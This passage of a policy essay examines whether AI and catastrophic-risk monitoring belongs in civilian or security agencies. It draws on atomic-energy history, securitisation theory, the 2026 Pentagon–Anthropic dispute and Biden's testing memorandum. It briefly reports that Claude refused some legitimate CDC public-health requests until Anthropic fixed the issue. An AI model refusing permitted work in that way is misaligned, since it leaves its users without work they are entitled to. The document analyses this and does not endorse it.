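The armed forces regained some influence in the spring. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military liaison board that could appeal to the President against the commission's decisions, and McMahon alone voted against it in committee. He warned that officers could "check every phone call, every memorandum written and the hiring of all personnel", according to Morrow (1946), a socialist journalist who opposed the amendment. After a public outcry, the senators narrowed the board's role to military matters. The physicist Wendell Furry, who had lobbied in Washington for a scientists' association,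 called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the President chose and the Senate confirmed. Scientists advised the commission through one committee and the armed forces through another, and a joint committee of Congress supervised it. In January 1947 the commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. It owned the country's fissionable material and built its nuclear weapons, so the civilian agency had a military mission from the start.

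### Secret from birth

McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets, and the senators rewrote the section to cover the "control" of information instead.

The rewritten section created a category called restricted data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. A document ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment somebody worked it out, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist who had never worked for the government could commit a crime by mailing a colleague something she had worked out herself.

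The Act's penalties were harsher than those in the bill the scientists had defeated. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could bring up to 20 years in prison, or death if a jury recommended it. The Act also cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Plans for international control failed soon afterwards, so Truman's commission never got the inspection agreements he had wanted it to carry out.

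Although the scientists had won the argument about who should be in charge, they had largely lost the one about openness, and the civilian commission now enforced the secrecy rules.

### Why Congress split the commission in 1974

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its reactors and protect the public from them. If the commission's safety staff demanded costly changes, they slowed the industry their colleagues were trying to build.

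The conflict affected what the commission published about catastrophes. A study it released in 1957 estimated that a very severe reactor accident could kill about 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 its researchers updated the study for larger reactors, and one estimate reached 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the update, and outsiders obtained the documents only in 1973, through the Freedom of Information Act. There was a scientific case for caution about publishing the estimates, because they were crude and the accident was very unlikely. But the commission was a poor judge of that case because publication threatened its programme.

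Its weapons work created a similar problem. From 1951 the commission exploded bombs above ground in Nevada while also measuring the fallout and reassuring people who lived downwind. Cancers caused by radiation take years to appear and look like any other cancer, so this was the kind of slow harm that civilian monitors should supposedly catch. Congress apologised to the people affected in 1990 and set up a fund to compensate them.

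By the early 1970s, critics of the Atomic Energy Commission argued that one agency could not both promote and police nuclear reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Legal Authority's *Atomic Energy Act* notes that the Department of Energy absorbed the latter's work in 1977. The nuclear weapons factories remained largely outside the regulator's reach. Congress gave them an independent safety board in 1988, but the board can only recommend changes.

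The history supports part of the civilian case, because it shows that mission conflict is real and that lawmakers can reduce it by dividing an agency. It does not show that civilians are more open or independent than soldiers. The commission was secretive because of the law on restricted data, and its independence was compromised because it built bombs and wanted reactors to succeed. A government that wants an open and independent AI monitor has to require it by law to publish, and has to give the job of promoting AI to another body.

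### Strategic rivalry and acceptable risk

A monitor also needs a standard for deciding when a danger is serious enough to act on. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that military and strategic aims are weakening this standard for AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They use "risk threshold" to mean the level of risk above which somebody must act and below which society may accept the danger.

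Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered the numerical analysis of risk, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the accepted risks of everyday life. A limit like this gives engineers a figure to test a design against. On one common scale, a safety system with the highest rating may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one with the lowest may fail up to once in ten. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate the risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept.

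Nobody has set such figures for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, without them, talk of an arms race with China has made fast adoption a goal in itself, and developers have replaced established safety engineering with general tests of what a model can do. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions, not "vehicles" in general. A high score on a set of puzzles would be little evidence of how often a model misidentifies a target. Their main institutional example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to determine how to evaluate such models for defence. It took the general approach, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They add that company secrecy and military classification together make independent scrutiny harder.

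The paper gives a plausible account of the incentives, but it does not measure whether the Pentagon accepts more risk from AI than it did from earlier software. Supporters of a civilian monitor also cannot easily rely on it, because Khlaaf and Myers West put most of the blame on AI companies and AI safety organisations. They criticise Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, for taking a similar approach to Task Force Lima. They want the armed forces to keep their own long-established safety standards, and a defence agency that applied those standards strictly might satisfy them better than a civilian one that ran general tests.

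Their criticism would also apply to Ortega's "national security case", which concerns what a model might enable across many uses. In his defence, a monitor sometimes has to assess whether a new model gives attackers new abilities when nobody has yet chosen a use for it, and tests for a single application cannot show that.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a dispute over who may limit the military use of AI. The dispute is an imperfect test of mission conflict, because Anthropic was a supplier and not a monitor. But Anthropic told a defence department that a technology was unfit for certain uses, and a monitor might have to do the same.

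The Defense Department had used Claude since 2024 and had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a condition of every department contract to buy AI.

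Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

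Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. The dispute was therefore less about current plans than about who should make the final decision. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best case for his position. The institute argues that officials who answer to the President and the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

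At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Yet the department kept negotiating with the company and was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran in March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The NSA, part of the same department, also kept working with Anthropic, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported.

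Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that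 openly builds limits into its products.

The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits on military use. Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority in Washington thought that Anthropic could train the limits into the model, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. The government's one real example of refusals came from 2025, when Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that a supplier's safeguards can interfere with a civilian health monitor's work too.

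Supporters of a civilian monitor worry most about the penalty in the dispute. The department could have bought another model, as Lin pointed out, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. A department official who reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about autonomous weapons would have seen what happened to the company after it said so publicly. In October, seventeen former national security officials also warned that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any that the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

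Supporters of embedding can answer that a monitor only reports, whereas Anthropic was trying to restrict what the armed forces could do. They could add that Trump's order also bound civilian agencies, so moving a monitor to a civilian department would not have put it beyond his reach. The monitor's own statute would have to protect it, for instance by giving its leaders fixed terms and the right to publish without approval.

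The appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

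## The case against treating speculative risks as security threats

Some critics care less about which agency monitors catastrophic risks than about how it describes them, since a civilian ministry can declare a virus a threat to national survival as easily as a defence department can. They fear that once people accept that survival is at stake, a government can act in secret, suspend rights and ignore objections it would normally have to answer. They worry most about speculative threats, meaning possible harms with no past cases to base estimates on, because it is hard to show afterwards that the government overreacted. Other scholars think that governments neglect these dangers because they have never given them the priority that security threats receive.

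### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The critics' theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars named after the city where several of them worked. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They left aside whether a danger is real and asked how people come to treat it as a security issue. Their account has five parts:

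- **The speaker:** somebody with enough authority to get a hearing, such as a minister, a general or a well-known scientist.
- **The referent object:** whatever the speaker wants to protect. This is usually a state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or a species.
- **The claim:** the speaker argues that the referent object will not survive unless somebody acts now.
- **The audience:** the people whose agreement the speaker needs, such as voters, legislators or senior officers.
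- **Exceptional measures:** steps that the audience would normally reject, such as detention without trial.

Suppose a government's chief scientist tells the cabinet that a skilled amateur will soon be able to build smallpox from mail-order DNA. She claims that one release could kill millions and that it would be too late to act after the first cases. The scientist is the speaker, and the country's population is the referent object. This is only an attempt at securitisation. If ministers respond by asking DNA suppliers to check their customers, and a parliamentary committee argues over the cost, the issue remains in ordinary politics. If ministers and legislators accept that the country may not survive, they might let the police search laboratories without warrants or make it a crime to publish a gene sequence. Buzan and his co-authors considered an issue securitised once the audience's agreement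 had made such measures possible, even if they were never used.

The theory concerns what the cabinet gives up if it agrees with the scientist, and it doesn't settle whether she is right. The Copenhagen scholars generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where opponents can still question the evidence and bargain over the response.

It can be hard to tell ordinary politics from exceptional measures. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against two Anthropic models. A scholar could reasonably call it either routine regulation, because it relied on existing export controls, or an exceptional measure, because every user lost access.

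In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to claims made on behalf of something larger than a state, and called this macrosecuritisation. During the Cold War, for example, American leaders spoke of defending the "free world", and campaigners against nuclear weapons spoke for all of humanity.

### Threats, risks and where to stop

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) uses Olaf Corry's 2012 distinction between threats and risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as a group that has grown a dangerous virus and plans to release it. A risk is a set of conditions that make harm possible. In the smallpox example, these would include cheap DNA synthesis, published genomes and many trained biologists.

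A government can tell when it has dealt with a specific threat, such as a group making a virus, because the police have arrested the group and destroyed the virus. It is much harder to tell when it has dealt with a general condition, such as wide access to the methods for making one. Officials could license DNA synthesisers, but students would still learn how to use them. They could vet the students, but the methods would still be in old journals. If they restricted the journals, people might still get the methods from an AI model. Each step might make an attack less likely, but none would make it impossible, and officials would have no clear way to know when they had done enough.

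In his work on climate policy, Corry thought the language of risk encouraged precaution and long-term planning, and he did not conclude that governments should ignore dangerous conditions. Governments can adopt precautions such as building codes and vaccine stockpiles without identifying an enemy or declaring an emergency. Hobson and Corry worry about combining precaution with emergency powers, because a government that applies those powers to every condition that might lead to disaster has a reason to keep them indefinitely.

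If a monitor describes a high score on a test of an AI model's hacking skills as a "threat", ministers may respond as though an attack were under way. The monitor can reduce this risk by distinguishing evidence of what a model can do from evidence that somebody plans to use it for harm, such as an intercepted message about attacking a hospital.

### Deudney's argument about the environment

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney made a related argument in 1990, in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*. The Cold War was ending, and some environmentalists hoped governments would give their cause the money and urgency they had given defence.

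Deudney thought that treating pollution as a security threat would confuse two very different problems. Disease and accidents kill many people, but they aren't usually called threats to national security. If the term covers everything that harms people, it means little more than "bad". War involves deliberate violence by an organised enemy, whereas pollution is mostly a side effect of things people do for other reasons. Armed forces are secretive and centralised because they have to defeat opponents, but to reduce pollution, a government has to change how its own citizens live and cooperate with foreigners.

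He also thought that appeals to national security would draw on nationalism, which could lead people to blame other countries for a shared problem. He doubted that environmental decline would cause many wars between states, partly because buying resources is usually cheaper than conquering the land that contains them.

Some of these concerns also arise in the debate over climate change. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) lists the dangers that critics associate with the security label, including secrecy, state violence, stronger executives and the suspension of individual rights. It also notes that many government agencies and international institutions already call climate change a security issue. They have done so for years, but this has led neither to emergency rule over emissions nor to the rapid cuts some supporters of the label hoped for. Calling something a security issue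 may often change less than either side expects.

Deudney's argument applies well to asteroids, laboratory accidents and AI systems that fail in ways their makers did not intend. It is weaker for a terrorist with a virus or a foreign intelligence service that steals an AI model, because these are real enemies who may benefit from openness. His argument therefore supports keeping the security label off some catastrophic risks, but not all.

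### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry mainly criticise "existential security", a proposal by the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears to make humanity's survival the aim of security policy. They credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly taken the word for granted. But they doubt that anyone can speak for humanity without also speaking for a particular country, class or group of experts.

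People differ in how exposed they are to extreme risks and in how much they have done to cause them. Speaking of a single endangered humanity can hide both differences. Hobson and Corry also point out that powerful states have used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation while treating some people as less than fully human.

Critics also worry that calling these risks "security" threats would bring in the habits of national security. The Copenhagen School's model describes how states talked about security after the Second World War, when the United States replaced its ministry of war with institutions of "national security". That way of talking assumes an enemy and a sovereign who decides when the normal rules no longer apply. There is no world government to make such decisions for the planet, so the strongest states would probably make them.

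Suppose an American agency announced that a Chinese data centre was about to train an AI system that endangered everyone, and that the United States had to disable the centre. The agency might be right, but the attack would also set back America's main rival. Other governments would have no good way of telling whether the United States was acting to prevent a catastrophe or to weaken China.

Hobson and Corry give no example of a government abusing the idea of existential security in this way, and they present much of their critique as questions. They warn about what could happen, based on what states have done in the name of national security and civilisation. They do not show that such abuse would also happen if many countries jointly controlled the monitor and could check its findings.

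### Measures justified by contested estimates

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the best-known estimates of human extinction risk are too uncertain to justify drastic action. They think the subject is important, and when they wrote the paper they worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study it.

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier put it above one in four, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave a one-in-two chance of collapse or extinction by 2100. The estimates differ partly because they don't all describe the same outcome, but there is also no record of past human extinctions to test them against. In his book, Ord called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk". Cremer and Kemp worry that politicians and the public will treat such figures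 as scientific measurements.

The problem gets worse when researchers multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people today. Almost any surveillance programme would pass this test if its designers thought it might help a little, but so would abolishing it if someone else thought the programme made permanent tyranny very slightly more likely. Agencies can't use the calculation to guide decisions without a reliable way to estimate these tiny changes, which doesn't exist at present.

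Cremer and Kemp also argue that the response to a danger can itself be dangerous. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", the habit governments have of using a crisis to reassert their authority. One study they cite found that more people died in natural disasters when the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments that rely on emergency powers may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons.

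During the Cold War, the fear of a sudden Soviet attack helped give one person, the American president, the authority to launch a nuclear war. The reason was practical, since missiles could arrive in about half an hour, before Congress could have met. But the arrangement outlasted the Cold War, and it is hard to know whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

Cremer and Kemp would let research on unlikely dangers continue. They suggest that researchers first check whether a danger is plausible enough to deserve much attention, and that they count the risks of the response as part of the overall risk. They would also put major recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would hear and debate the evidence before deciding.

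Democratic approval is sometimes a weak safeguard when people are frightened. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. An assembly that met for several months before a crisis might be more careful. It would therefore be best to agree in advance on what evidence would justify each measure, because there may be no time once an outbreak begins.

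### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is a good test of these objections because it draws an extreme conclusion from premises that are not obviously false.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be due more to luck than to caution. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that a nuclear bomb would require rare materials and a huge industrial effort. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery.

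His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Scientists will keep inventing things, and they cannot reliably tell which inventions will be dangerous or take them back afterwards.
- One of these inventions may make mass destruction cheap and easy.
- Among billions of people, a few would use it, whatever the consequences for themselves.
- The police cannot stop nearly everyone who might try, and states cannot reliably cooperate on problems that threaten them all.

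If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people today. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in this position would almost certainly suffer devastation, which he defines as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He also describes other kinds of black ball. A technology might let one great power destroy another without fear of retaliation, or an experiment might go wrong in a way its designers had not foreseen. An activity that does little damage each time might become catastrophic when millions of people do it. Some of these dangers call for stronger cooperation between governments more than for policing.

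For a weapon that anyone could make at home, however, the police would have to catch almost every attempt to make one. Bostrom writes that this would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which might have to be in place before the weapon is invented. He imagines everybody wearing an ironically named "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers could send drones or police to intervene.

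Cremer and Kemp call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is not quite fair. He did not claim to know that the world is vulnerable in this way, and he acknowledged that a surveillance system could help a tyrant. He presented the hypothesis as one reason to build such a system, and people would have to weigh it against the reasons not to.

Cremer and Kemp's objections vary in strength. They say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. That is a good reason to doubt existing programmes, but those programmes are far less thorough than the one Bostrom imagines. They also argue that governments can stop a dangerous technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification appears to have curtailed further research.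 But changing the weather required aircraft and a state programme, so it was much easier to ban than a weapon made from household materials would be.

Critics make a stronger argument when they ask who would run the surveillance. Armies, powerful states and large technology companies are among the most likely creators of catastrophic technologies, and they would also control the surveillance. A system that watched only ordinary citizens would do nothing about a secret government laboratory. Monitoring the laboratory too would require an overseer whom the government could not dismiss, and it is hard to see who that would be.

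Corry's distinction adds the further objection that the hypothesis is about inventions that do not yet exist, so there is no suspect to arrest and no date after which the danger has passed. If fifty years went by without a catastrophe, people could still disagree about whether surveillance had prevented one or had never been necessary. A monitoring agency that had to justify its powers with evidence of a particular danger would be much easier to limit.

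### Sears's case for security language

Sears accepted that calling something a security issue could be dangerous, but he thought that avoiding the word also had drawbacks. Governments find money and attention for whatever they believe their survival depends on, but they have repeatedly failed to do so for dangers that threaten everyone. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) argued that security has always meant protecting something from threats to its survival, so the word is accurate for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic if either could end civilisation.

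Sears thought the existing kinds of security were unsuited to dealing with catastrophic risks. "Human security" concentrates on the welfare of individuals, while "national security" protects one state against others. The latter could make the danger worse, because a government worried about its rivals might build a dangerous technology faster, even if this put its own citizens at greater risk. Sears proposed keeping the urgency of security language but applying it to humanity as a whole.

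This is a serious answer to Deudney, who feared that security language would make people more nationalistic, but a weaker one to Hobson and Corry, who doubt that the two can be separated. Sears shared some of their concern. Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), published after Sears died that year, quotes him as asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" Sears added that his own work had glossed over differences between people.

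### Atomic energy, germ weapons and AI

Sears tested his ideas in his doctoral dissertation, which examines why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. According to its abstract, reproduced in the online memorial *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, no world body can declare an emergency on everyone's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears argues that they are more likely to agree when their leaders see the danger as one to humanity. Leaders who think mainly of their own nation come to fear a rival more than the shared danger.

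Three things affect which view wins in his account: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each view's advocates have at home, and what political leaders believe. He examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014.

The American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations in June 1946 to create an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and objected to losing its veto over punishments for violations. Both governments spoke of saving humanity from atomic war, but neither would accept a period in which the other had the advantage. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

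The talks on biological weapons ended in a convention that states signed in 1972, after President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969. According to Belfield, Sears thought the great powers had also reached agreement on nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), but not on climate change, biodiversity loss, AI or the abolition of nuclear weapons.

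Belfield disputes the biological case because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from that programme. The convention had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme.

American motives also complicate the case. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and many of its officials doubted that germ weapons would be much use in war. They also had reason to fear that other countries would acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon could therefore serve humanity and the national interest at the same time. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies Sears's framework to nuclear war and concludes that it can succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. If that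 is right, appeals to humanity and to national security do not have to compete. But it may also mean that leaders talk about humanity when they have little to lose by cooperating, in which case such talk would result from agreement rather than cause it.

Two later studies give further reasons for pessimism about macrosecuritisation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, looked at nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers tend to treat such dangers as permanent features of the world. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how the atomic bomb became so hard to give up even though it could destroy humanity. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, notes that people disagreed at the time about whether the bomb endangered humanity. People disagree about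 advanced AI in the same way, and describing it as a security threat cannot resolve the disagreement, because an audience has to believe in the danger before it will accept that there is an emergency.

### Futerman and the race for advanced AI

In 2024 Gideon Futerman used Sears's cases to criticise *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before China did. He expected the government to lead this work through a large national project. He thought a lead of a year or two over China would give the United States time to slow down at the critical moment and make the technology safe.

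Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". He argued that Aschenbrenner had presented China as the main danger, although the AI itself might endanger both China and the United States. Sears attributes the failure to bring the atomic bomb under international control to this way of thinking.

Futerman also doubted that the United States would slow down once it was ahead. American scientists began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after it became clear that Germany was not close to building one. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" although the United States was ahead. If officials believe that national survival depends on winning, they may try to protect a lead instead of using the time to work on safety. He feared that a secret national project would also sideline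 the scientists most likely to object, as happened to some who had worked on the bomb.

Sears's definition of failure weakens Futerman's argument. Sears counted a macrosecuritisation as a failure if states did too little to reduce the danger, so it is partly true by definition that failure is bad for safety. The historical question is whether national framing caused the failures, and a handful of cases in which states also had strong conflicting interests cannot settle it. Futerman also did not show that the United States and China would agree to a pause if people described AI as a danger to humanity. Aschenbrenner's defenders can fairly say that a plan for cooperation has to include what to do if the other side refuses.

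Futerman's more modest point is easier to accept. Governments can use ordinary laws to protect AI models from theft, require tests and set technical standards, without first declaring a race for national survival. A monitor could support all of this work without deciding whether the larger danger is a rival state, the technology or both.

### What policymakers said about the language

Nathan and Hyams provide some evidence about how such language comes across inside government. They interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, including civil servants at the United Nations, the European Commission, the US Congress and the British government, as well as people from companies and civil society. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered what dangers technology might bring over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with them and what stood in the way. The researchers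 then looked for patterns in the transcripts without starting from a hypothesis.

Many of the obstacles interviewees described had little to do with whether an issue counted as a security threat. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as a one-off. Another interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next problem. A health security specialist said that a finance ministry will ask what "preparedness" means and what return it will get on the money, and that there is no standard answer.

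Interviewees also disagreed about the term "global catastrophic risk". One said it scares senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to the language officials already use, might work better. Another hoped that within a few years he could tell a four-star general that he worked on existential risk without sounding like "a doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams suggest familiar terms may be more persuasive inside government, while more dramatic language may help make the public aware of the problem. Their questions did not compare security language with the alternatives, so the study cannot show which would raise more money or lead to better policy.

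One interviewee described getting results without anyone declaring an emergency. He persuaded a senior congressional aide that part of the problem deserved more attention, and together they changed a few words in a directive. By his account, the change sent a significant amount of money to ethics research, although the member of Congress did not particularly care about the issue or understand it.

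## The case for dividing the work between civilian and security bodies

Supporters of dividing the work want a civilian body to lead catastrophic-risk monitoring and publish the results, while security agencies run only the tests that need secret knowledge. Suppose a developer is about to release an AI model that is unusually good at hacking. Civilian testers could measure how often the model breaks into practice networks built from public information, and publish the scores. Intelligence officers could then try the model against defences they know about from secret work, and tell the civilian testers whether the result changes the overall assessment. The civilian testers would disclose in their public report that classified tests had taken place, even if they could not describe them.

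This arrangement addresses several objections to embedding. Most of the staff would not need security clearances, foreign partners would deal with a scientific office, and an agency that breaks into computers would not decide alone what the public learns. But the two organisations would have to agree on who does what, and the civilian one would have to endorse conclusions based partly on tests outsiders cannot see.

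### President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI

President Biden ordered a division of this kind in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. He split the testing of frontier models between three bodies:

- **The AI Safety Institute**, a civilian office in the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST), would lead unclassified tests before release. These covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act harmfully on its own.
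- **The NSA** had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive hacking.
- **The Energy Department**, which builds America's nuclear weapons, would lead on nuclear and radiological risks, using both classified and unclassified tests.

The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had to jointly plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. They also had to consider how to stop anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development.

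Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the clearest case for involving a security agency, because examiners have to handle restricted data about bomb design. Biden told the Energy Department to complete its initial tests of a model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, its staff would also test versions they had modified to perform better, since someone who stole a model could modify it too.

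The AI Safety Institute was the government's main contact for developers, so a company would not have to reconcile conflicting advice from several agencies. Other agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If one of these agencies found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer.

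Biden left some of the problems of embedding in place. Testing was voluntary, and although the institute had to report to the President at least once a year, nobody had to publish the results. Agencies that wanted to use AI for national security would also evaluate it themselves, so a department eager to adopt a model would still judge whether it was good enough.

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The government has published nothing comparable about the classified tests, which makes it hard to judge how well the civilian and classified work fitted together. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), less than 20 months after Biden signed the original.

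### Four national cybersecurity centres

National cybersecurity centres, which have a longer record than AI testing bodies, warn the public about software flaws, while other parts of their governments use such flaws to spy or to search suspects' phones. One way to measure the separation between the two jobs is to find the lowest-ranking official responsible for both.

| Country | Centre | Host | Lowest official responsible for both jobs |
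|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency | Director of GCHQ |
| Germany | BSI | Interior ministry | Interior minister |
| Switzerland | BACS | Defence department | Defence minister |
| France | ANSSI | Prime minister's security secretariat | Prime minister |

Britain opened its cybersecurity centre inside GCHQ in 2016 so that it could draw on the agency's intelligence and technical staff. Ministers also wanted to give companies a single place to call, because several agencies had shared the work. Critics say GCHQ has an interest in leaving some software flaws unfixed. In 2018 GCHQ publicly outlined how it decides which flaws to disclose. The head of the cybersecurity centre chairs the committee that settles the hardest cases, and a senior judge reviews the process.

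Some evidence suggests the defenders can win these arguments. In 2019 the centre told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that could have let an attack spread between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. GCHQ would presumably have found the flaw useful, but outsiders do not know how many similar ones it has kept secret. The centre also says Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from about 5% in mid-2016 to about 3% in late 2017, after it began asking hosting companies to remove them. A civilian agency could probably have made the same requests.

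Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service. It became a separate civilian agency in 1991, partly so that businesses and the public could get security advice from a body other than an intelligence service. But it reports to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, and both of those want ways into encrypted devices. Critics have long called for the BSI to be more independent.

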